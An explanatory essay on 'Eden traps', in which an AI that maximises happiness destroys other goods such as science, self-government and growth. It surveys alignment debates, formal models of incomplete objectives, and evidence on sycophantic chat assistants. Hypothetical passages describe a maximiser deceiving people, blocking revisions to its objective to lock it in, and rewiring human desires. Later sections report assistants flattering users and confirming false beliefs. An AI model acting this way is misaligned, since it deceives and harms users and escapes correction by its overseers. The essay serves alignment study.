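# Eden traps: how an AI that maximises happiness could destroy other things of value

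## What it means for an AI to maximise happiness correctly

An Eden trap is a lasting, happy world that a powerful AI creates by maximising happiness, but in which other things people value are permanently lost. Imagine a planet run by such an AI some centuries from now. Nobody goes hungry or lonely. People enjoy their days and, when asked, sincerely say they are satisfied with their lives. The AI settles all public questions because politics made people miserable. It has shut down the sciences because they brought more frustration than delight, and it raises each generation to be content with what the last one had. The happiness is real, but people have permanently stopped governing, making discoveries and becoming much different from their grandparents.

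The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems goals whose results people would endorse. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option scoring highest on its objective, however small the gain over the next best. In an Eden trap, the happiness fits a valid notion of happiness, meaning an account that gets happiness itself right rather than a stand-in such as smiles or approval. The loss is permanent because of lock-in, a state of the world that nobody within it can change. A pleasant century after which people could take back control of their affairs would not be an Eden trap. The missing goods might be self-government, growth, contact with reality, or development far beyond the present human condition. The definition leaves open whether such a world is an existential catastrophe, an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently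 and drastically reduces its potential. It also leaves open whether the missing goods were ever good in themselves, which some philosophers deny.

### Proxy failures, misconceptions and omissions

An AI tasked with making people happy can go wrong in several ways, and most of the well-known examples are not Eden traps. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) collects a handful of them. In one, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal "make us smile" paralyses human faces into constant smiles. This is a proxy failure. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it can stop matching what they want when an AI optimises for it. In this case, the people smiling need not be happy.

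In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. This AI targets a mental state rather than its outward signs, but many people would say that it targets the wrong one. We can call this error a misconception of happiness.

In an omission, the AI understands happiness correctly and produces a great deal of it, but in doing so destroys other goods that are not part of its objective. Only omissions create Eden traps. Better sensors might fix a proxy failure, and better psychology might fix a misconception, but neither would give the AI a reason to protect goods outside its objective.

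An AI could also make mistakes in adding up happiness across people. Aliman and Kester quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's case of an AI that makes all people happy by killing everyone, since nobody is then left to be unhappy. They add that a richer goal would not help, because an AI whose task was to make all people flourish could do the same, or carry out a secret genocide until the few uninformed survivors all flourished.

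### The exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made one of the earliest detailed proposals for a happiness-seeking AI. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected governing such machines by laws, because laws are ambiguous and he feared a super-intelligent machine would find loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced the behaviour that led to it and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and to value health and wealth. Hibbard saw some of the danger and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as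 average happiness, which might reward it for the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked the proposal on a mailing list in May 2003. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes the passage and answers it. Yudkowsky argued that "euphoride", evidently a drug that induces euphoria, would satisfy the machine's values, which is a charge of misconception. He argued that quintillions of tiny mannequins with the right expressions would also satisfy them, which is a charge of proxy failure. Hibbard replied that both scenarios describe a reflex and have nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He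 wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Two years later, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) made the target explicit. He asked for machines that value people's expression of long-term life satisfaction and that weight future rewards heavily enough not to pander to immediate pleasure. This answers the drug objection well, because if happiness consists in life satisfaction, a machine with that value no longer has a crude idea of happiness.

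The proxy objection was harder to answer. In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

In the essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered by separating two abilities. Telling two images apart is easy because a computer can compare their pixels. Sorting images into "smile" and "not a smile" as a particular person would is much harder, because it depends on information that the images do not contain. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of dividing them into two classes. Any realistic set of labelled examples is consistent with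 a vast number of these divisions. For example, training photographs of smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats fit equally well a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smileys and one that excludes them. The machine's concept depends on how it generalises, so it might distinguish molecular smileys from human smiles perfectly and still classify both as smiles.

Extra intelligence would not correct the goal either. Yudkowsky (2006) writes in *Re: Two draft papers* that the AI is the code, so nobody hands it the code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing.

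By then Hibbard had changed his design. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) pointed to a 2004 version in which one set of processes keeps relearning what counts as a happy human, rewarded by people's agreement, while another set learns to produce happiness in that sense. In the last round Hibbard disowned hard-wired recognition and argued that people share a firm consensus on what a human is, which a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky thought this only replaced one proxy with another, since a machine that valued agreement could build molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

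Yudkowsky is more convincing on this point, since a machine can know what people mean by "smile" without that knowledge guiding its actions. But he did not show that every learner must generalise badly, and Hibbard was right to ask for a general argument rather than a vivid example. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells the dispute and accepts that badly specified goals are a real problem, citing reward hacking, in which an AI exploits loopholes in the measure it is meant to maximise. He also argues that large language models absorb human values implicitly from the text they learn from. If so, a machine with a decent working concept of happiness is easier to imagine now than in 2003, so it is worth asking what would happen if Hibbard's machine worked exactly as he hoped.

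Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, put nearly that question to Hibbard in June 2006. He began with the familiar worry that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied, in a further message to the list, that people in that condition do not match what most of us recognise as long-term life satisfaction. Powell then argued that he had a rich moral system while the AI had only "make humans happy", and that no patch would make that enough. This is close to a charge of omission. Hibbard answered that sympathy for everyone, filtered through dealings with people, would grow into a moral system of its own. He allowed that the machine might need other motives, but added that the most moral parts of himself seemed to be driven by concern for other people's happiness.

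Yudkowsky's essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the fuller argument for omission, though it has other targets. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said that he would never take them. He argues that all value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the only consequence we care about.Demonstrating that it figures in most of our decisions, or even that it is the most important consequence of every one, is not enough. Yudkowsky also cares whether a discovery took place, as well as whether someone enjoyed it, and whether people reached their situation by their own efforts or because someone else controlled them. His essay describes one man's values and cannot prove that they are sound, but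 it shows the omission clearly because he grants that the pill-taker is happy.

### Happiness, well-being and value

How much of value an AI leaves out when it maximises happiness depends on what happiness is, and there are three main accounts. The first is that happiness is pleasure, a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The second is that it is life satisfaction, a person's favourable judgement of her life as a whole. The third, which has roots in the Greek idea of *eudaimonia*, is that happiness is flourishing, or living well by exercising one's capacities. A mountaineer on the third day of a storm is getting little pleasure, but she may be satisfied with her life, and many would say that she is flourishing.

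The choice among these accounts affects whether a failure counts as a misconception of happiness or an omission of something else of value. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, draw on neuroscience that describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. An AI with this notion of pleasure could use drugs or surgery to apply the maximum gloss to every sensation, or to a single one that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground. If happiness is pleasure, the person on the ground is as happy as anyone can be, and whatever has gone wrong is an omission. If happiness is life satisfaction or flourishing, that person may not be happy at all, and the AI has misconceived its task. Powell and Hibbard's disagreement was partly of this kind.

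Well-being is a wider idea than happiness in the first two senses. It covers whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and philosophers sort theories of it into three families:

- Hedonism: only pleasant experience is good in itself, and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself.
- Desire satisfaction: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants.
- Objective lists: some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

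Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that desire theories would be a safeguard, even though most people want more than pleasure. People's desires are often incoherent and conflict with those of others, so a maximiser might do better by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. These new desires would be truly satisfied, without any illusion, but people would have lost the desires they used to have.

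Psychologists likewise tend to measure happiness as one ingredient among several. Aliman and Kester describe the PERMA scheme, whose five elements are positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. An AI that maximised only positive emotions would get just one of these elements right.

Some goods may matter without being good for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people have held to be valuable in themselves. Besides pleasure and happiness, the list includes truth, beauty in objects contemplated, freedom, adventure, and a just distribution of goods and evils. Suppose the members of two civilisations are equally well off, but one civilisation understands the laws of nature while the other believes a pleasant mythology. Someone who thinks the first civilisation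 is better believes in goods that benefit no one. Others think a good must benefit someone. Yudkowsky is a pluralist (he thinks several things, including happiness, are good in themselves), but he would see no value in a screensaver making beautiful images in a closed room that nobody ever enters. If some goods do benefit no one, even an AI with a perfect theory of well-being could leave something out.

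### The dilemma about "valid"

One objection is that nothing could meet the definition of an Eden trap. If the AI's notion of happiness is wide enough to include growing, governing oneself and knowing the truth, then an AI that maximises happiness maximises these things too. If the notion leaves them out, it is hardly valid, and the disaster results from the AI's wrong idea of happiness rather than from its omitting other values.

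A correct account of happiness need not be a complete account of value. A government that understood health perfectly, and had no other aim, might ban mountaineering, wine and late nights. Its critics would object that people care about other things too, not that it had misunderstood health. Similarly, someone can be right that happiness is pleasure or life satisfaction and still think that a world with nothing else in it is a poor one. Ordinary speech allows for this view. Aliman and Kester quote the psychologists Diener and Biswas-Diener, who hold that people "need to be happy for the right reasons", which makes sense only if people can also be happy for the wrong reasons.

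A wide notion of happiness gives less protection than the dilemma implies. Hibbard's picture of a happy person includes freedom and meaningful work, but the machine in his design values expressions of satisfaction, and it values freedom only as one of the conditions that usually produce them. Even if "happiness" is defined to include growth and autonomy, it will probably leave out other goods, such as justice, beauty or the far future development of the species, and an AI could sacrifice those. Only a notion that included everything of value would close the gap completely. "Maximise happiness" would then mean "maximise the good", and the builders would still have to work out what is good, which they had hoped to avoid by aiming at happiness.

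Hedonists can accept the narrow notion and still deny that it leaves out anything of value. They hold that happiness is pleasure and that only pleasure is good in itself, so a complete account of happiness is also a complete account of what is good in itself. They can agree that people value self-government and discovery, and explain this by the enjoyment these things have usually brought. On their view, if the people in the world described at the start are at least as happy as they would otherwise have been, that world has lost some customary sources of happiness but nothing else of worth.

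## Why a maximiser gives up goods it does not count

An AI that maximised happiness could end science and self-government, even if it had nothing against them, because it could use the resources and control they need to produce happiness instead. Science needs laboratories, energy and the working lives of talented people, many of whom spend years on ideas that fail. Self-government needs time for argument and, above all, control over decisions, which people sometimes use to choose things that make them unhappy.

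### The resource argument

Suppose that an AI's objective counts only happiness, and that a student spends an hour a day struggling with algebra. If an hour of music would make her happier, both that afternoon and over her whole life, swapping the two raises the AI's score. Losing the algebra does not lower the score, because the objective has no term for algebra. The AI makes the swap, then repeats it for other hours and other students. A human planner would probably stop at some point, because she would value algebra more as it became rarer. The AI's objective gives the last mathematician no more weight than the first, so the AI stops only when it has nothing left to trade or when further trades would add no happiness.

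The argument assumes that the goods compete for limited resources, that the AI controls how to divide them, and that more resources always produce at least a little more happiness. If happiness had a ceiling and the AI could reach it with half the world's resources, it would have no obvious need for the other half. A strict maximiser might take the other half anyway, to make the happiness slightly more secure.

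The resource argument also assumes that the AI takes every gain, however small. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that real systems will behave like this. She notes that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so any physical system only approximates it. She describes machines that might keep a room at 68 degrees, ranging from a thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire. Grace expects customers to prefer something much less extreme, because an AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal so thoroughly would be a bad product. If she is right, the argument is much weaker for the AI systems that people will buy.

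### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts, which can never list everything that one party wants from the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, drew the parallel with AI and urged researchers to treat gaps in an AI's objective as a fundamental problem rather than as poor engineering. Human employees fill many of the gaps in their contracts because they consider the consequences of doing what their community regards as wrong, but an AI will do this only if its builders find a way to make it do so.

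*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early formal statement of the resource argument. In its model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the human cares about, and her utility U(s) rises whenever any of them rises. The possible states are those that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum, b_i.

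The human cannot describe everything she wants, so she gives the robot an objective Ũ that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world continuously to make Ũ as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Ũ a proxy, but it may measure its J attributes perfectly. Its flaw is that it leaves out the other attributes, and this kind of omission causes Eden traps.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state s*, every attribute k that Ũ leaves out ends up at its minimum, so s*_k = b_k. Suppose an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it by a small amount ε and use the resulting slack in the constraint to raise a counted attribute by some amount δ. This would increase Ũ, so s* could not have been the final state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not find the result surprising, and they add that the final state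 need not be bad for the human.

For any level of utility u, however low, the second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee the robot will bring the human below u. The first is that the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one uncounted attribute has a low enough minimum. When the first condition holds for every u, it makes no difference which attributes the human puts in the objective or what method the robot uses.

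With some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility the human gains when the robot devotes a little more of its limited resources to that attribute. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful later.

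"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a recommender system, software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, leaving out diversity and also well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure. As the system maximises this objective, total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. Whichever pair of attributes the designers choose, they end up worse off than when they started.

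The first theorem is more useful than the second for Eden traps, because the second derives unlimited losses from attributes that can fall very far, and many goods cannot. Growth, for instance, reaches zero once nobody is learning anything, and it cannot fall further. The loss is then limited, and its size depends on how much the remaining happiness is worth by itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every uncounted attribute constant, so that any rise in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain for the human. This is hard to arrange because nobody has written down the uncounted attributes. The second is for the human to keep revising the objective to include whatever she cares about most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and does not interfere with her revisions.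 A happiness maximiser would have a motive to interfere, because adding growth to its objective would divert resources from happiness, and if it succeeded, its current objective would be locked in.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say it is unclear whether such scenarios would be easy to avoid, and they prove a broader result. They consider an AI with a fixed objective that scores outcomes and only approximates what its designer wants. Under certain conditions, such an AI causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough, unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. An incompetent AI is safe in their model, much as an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world. An AI with the right intermediate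 level of capability produces valuable outcomes.

This result probably does not cover Eden traps. Marklund and colleagues consider a world where nearly all outcomes are worth close to nothing, and they set the threshold for catastrophe between the value of optimising an arbitrary goal and the value of the world before the AI acts. Happiness is far from an arbitrary goal. Anyone who places a world full of happy people below the threshold must already think that happiness is worth little without the other goods.

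### Dividing 100 units between happiness and growth

To illustrate the loss with numbers, suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between direct happiness, h, and growth, g, and it maximises √h + 0.2√g. The square roots give each good diminishing returns. The AI values growth only for the small amount of pleasure it gives people, which the term 0.2√g measures.

At the best split, moving a small amount of resources either way gains nothing, so 1/(2√h) = 0.2/(2√g). This gives g = 0.04h, and since h and g must add up to 100, the AI chooses h = 96.15 and g = 3.85.

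Now suppose growth is as valuable as happiness and the two add up, so true value is √h + √g. The best split is 50 units each, worth 14.14, while the AI's split is worth 11.77, or 83% of the best possible. Suppose instead that true value is √(hg), so neither good is worth anything without the other. The best split is still 50 units each, but the AI's split now achieves only 38% of the best possible value. If growth no longer adds to happiness at all, the AI spends nothing on it and achieves 71% of the best possible value under the first formula and zero under the second.

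The same calculation works for stronger links between growth and happiness:

| Happiness that growth produces | Units the AI spends on growth | Share of best value if true value is √h + √g | Share of best value if true value is √(hg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71% | 0% |
| 0.2√g | 3.85 | 83% | 38% |
| 0.5√g | 20 | 95% | 80% |
| √g | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The size of the loss depends on how the goods combine and how far happiness requires them. The AI behaves identically in the last two columns, but someone who thinks goods add up will find its world disappointing, while someone who thinks they multiply may find it worthless. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the value of the future may be a product of factors. Even the 71% is high, because it assumes only two goods. If happiness were one of ten equally important goods that added up in the same way, a world with only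 happiness would have 32% of the best possible value.

### Whether happy people need the other goods

Nothing goes wrong in the bottom row of the table, and some people think this row describes human beings. People become listless without challenges, feel betrayed when they discover that someone has deceived them, and hate living under orders. An AI that understood happiness would therefore preserve challenge, truth and freedom to keep people happy. Hibbard expected something like this of his machines.

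Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering any attribute in their model always makes room to raise another, so no good ever helps to produce another good. If people could not be happy without growing, cutting growth would cut happiness too, and the proof of their first theorem would fail.

The objection is a good one against an AI with limited means, but a maximiser keeps a cause of happiness only while no other cause produces the same happiness with fewer resources. Suppose the AI invents a pastime that gives people all the pleasures of growth for half the resources, perhaps an endless series of puzzles that feel like progress but teach nothing. If p is the amount it puts into the pastime, happiness is now √h + 0.2√(g + 2p). The AI puts 92.6 units into direct happiness, 7.4 into the pastime and none into growth. It gives up all the remaining growth to raise its score by less than 2%,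 from 10.20 to 10.39.

Such substitutes are plausible because people's happiness depends heavily on how things seem to them. A voter who believes that her vote counts can feel the satisfaction of taking part whether or not it does. Since she would be miserable if she found out that it didn't, the AI has a reason either to be honest with her or to make sure she never finds out, and it will choose whichever takes fewer resources.

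The AI could also remove people's need for novelty. People tire of any pleasure they repeat too often, so an AI looking after ordinary humans would have to keep supplying new ones, and some of these might have to come from real discoveries. Changing people so that they never get bored might take fewer resources than supplying new pleasures forever.

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a successful mind would not have to keep boredom, even if boredom evolved because it is useful. Searching for new options is useful to almost any agent as a means, but most maximisers would search only as long as it was efficient and then spend most of their time repeating the best option found so far. Evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake. An AI could do whatever searching was still worth doing, and the people in its care could lose their boredom without becoming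 any less safe or well fed.

Some people would welcome the change. The post *against against boredom*, on the forum LessWrong, defends editing out boredom one day, once people know the full consequences. Its author admits that contentment with repetition might end all further growth, but suggests that the steps of growth may eventually become so small that the matter is worth reconsidering. A maximiser would not wait for people to understand what they were giving up, but would act as soon as it expected the score to rise.

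Altering people could still be difficult, or could spoil the happiness it was meant to produce, since someone who cannot be bored might also be unable to feel delight. And if happiness is flourishing, a person stuck in one pleasant routine is not happy. But if happiness is pleasure or life satisfaction, the objection holds only if a powerful AI would find no easier way to produce the same happiness, however long it searched.

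### Whether value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He supports this by imagining minds that each lack one part of human values. A mind that lacks only boredom replays a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another pursues the feelings that humans most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything except subjective experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible.

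He concludes that value is fragile as well as complicated, because losing just one of certain dimensions of value would make the future worthless. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value.

This is the √(hg) column of the table, applied to particular goods. The resource argument, which explains why uncounted goods disappear, does not depend on it. Someone can accept that argument and still think the happiness left behind is worth a great deal.

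Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual because each sets one component of value to zero, which shows little about what happens when an AI gets a component slightly wrong. She writes that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face with no nose does not look like a typical face. But image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people would make when writing down human values from memory, and Grace guesses that this seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that AI systems learn from large amounts of data. She adds that humans differ somewhat in their values, so an AI could miss one person's values by a small distance and do no worse than another human would. She asks what a nearly correct but disastrous set of values would look like, and whether it would value satisfaction slightly too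 much relative to joy.

The two-good example partly supports her. If the AI gives growth a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 and maximises √h + 0.9√g, it loses less than 1% of the best possible value in either column. But if it uses the same weight and overlooks diminishing returns, it maximises h + 0.9g. A unit spent on happiness then always scores higher than a unit spent on growth, so the AI spends all 100 units on happiness. The results are 71% and zero, the same as if it gave growth no weight at all. The AI therefore needs to learn that people want some of each good, as well as roughly how much they care about each.

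If Grace's objection is right, an AI that learns its values from a broad sample of human life is less likely to create an Eden trap. The objection does not apply to an AI whose builders make happiness its only goal, because they have set the other components to zero. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reject her case more generally. They argue that existing work answers her points or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. They also argue that current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe.

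The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, agrees with Grace that the examples are quite specific, but notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes the general claim too. Yudkowsky has written that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting world would fall off rapidly. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. In ordinary cases, a slightly wrong objective may rise and fall with the right one. For example, making people happier often goes with making them healthier, freer and better informed. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger range of possible worlds, where the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely,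 the best world according to the wrong objective will be about as good, on average, as a world picked at random. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation would fail.

Carlsmith raises two further difficulties for Yudkowsky. First, some people, including friends of his, endorse the worlds that Yudkowsky calls worthless, and would be content with endless repetition of the best experience or with bliss that has no connection to reality. Second, the argument also applies to disagreements between humans, because it sets no limit on how small a difference in values can make a future worthless. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the ideal pleasure would then have to regard each other's perfect futures as worthless. Carlsmith believes that many humans with that much power would do far better than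 this.

Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining that a single agent takes control of the whole future and optimises it as hard as possible. Humans have never had identical values, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any one of them from taking that much control. He adds that dividing power among several AIs would not help much if none of them cared about anything good, so the people who want other goods need some power of their own. For example, mathematicians with enough power to refuse could keep doing algebra even if an AI that valued only happiness tried to abolish it.

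## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Companies already train chat assistants partly on what pleases users, so researchers can check one step of the resource argument against real systems. The argument implies that if developers reward an assistant for approval and do not measure how it affects people's independent judgement, that judgement will suffer wherever the two conflict. Independent judgement here means forming beliefs by weighing evidence and making decisions that reflect one's own values. The two can conflict within a single reply. For example, a man who asks whether his business partner is cheating him, and plainly expects to hear yes, will probably prefer agreement to a question about his evidence.

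Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to produce replies that score well. Part of the score comes from people, who compare replies or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these judgments, and use its predictions in place of human ratings. A known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes the replies less accurate.

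### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its assistant ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

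OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model handled memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

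OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is a real case in which a developer gave user approval more weight and got a worse assistant that scored well on approval. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI published no measurements of the sycophancy and described its diagnosis as an early assessment. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. It did not report whether anyone's judgement got worse during those few days.

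### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked directly for damage to users' judgement. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Losing a skill is not enough, so a driver who relies on GPS and cannot navigate by the stars does not count as disempowered.

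A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could have disempowered the user. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human raters' grades.

The most common kind of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

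Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then regretted it and wrote that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because many people who regret taking an assistant's advice never tell it.

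Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by confirming their suspicions than by inventing falsehoods, which it seldom did. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and they built further beliefs on it. An assistant whose training favoured agreement would behave this way, but transcripts alone cannot show that training was the cause.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, those in which users had adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Those in which users had acted or judged against their own values scored well below average, probably because these users often expressed regret.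 Approval ratings therefore seem to reflect only the losses that users notice.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the ratings. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. People also choose whether to leave a rating, so the sample may contain an unusual number of troubled conversations. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but this could be because the models changed, different people left ratings, or users became more willing to confide in an assistant.

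One experiment in the paper tested whether stronger optimisation makes disempowering replies more common. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies to the same prompt and a preference model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, with up to 32 replies to each, and a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger optimisation barely changed the rate of disempowering replies.

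This result counts against the view that any training on human preferences erodes judgement. It is weaker evidence about training on raw approval, because this preference model had learned to reward honesty among other qualities. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also mild optimisation, and the AI model's grades of the replies were noisy enough to hide a modest effect.

### Experiments with sycophantic assistants

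Experimenters can vary how agreeable an assistant is and assign people to the versions at random, which removes some of the doubts about the Claude ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the "ordinary" version no special instructions. When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer on a test of truthfulness, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

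Two hundred people then used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would move it away from the most accurate version.

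However, the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, so the ratings gave no reason to make the ordinary version more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. People who talked to the objective version were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary one to end up less confident in their views, which may be an improvement when the question is contested. Each version was tested on about 50 people, and conversations on each policy question lasted at most seven turns, so the studies could easily have missed small effects on judgement.

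*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. In studies of personal conflicts, people became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still trusted the sycophantic models more, which an earlier paper called a "perverse incentive".

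The main contrary evidence comes from a larger experiment, with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Advice from an AI made people's decisions less polarised overall, even though the AI tended to offer considerations that supported what they were already inclined to do. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy. They also found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic adviser, and that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

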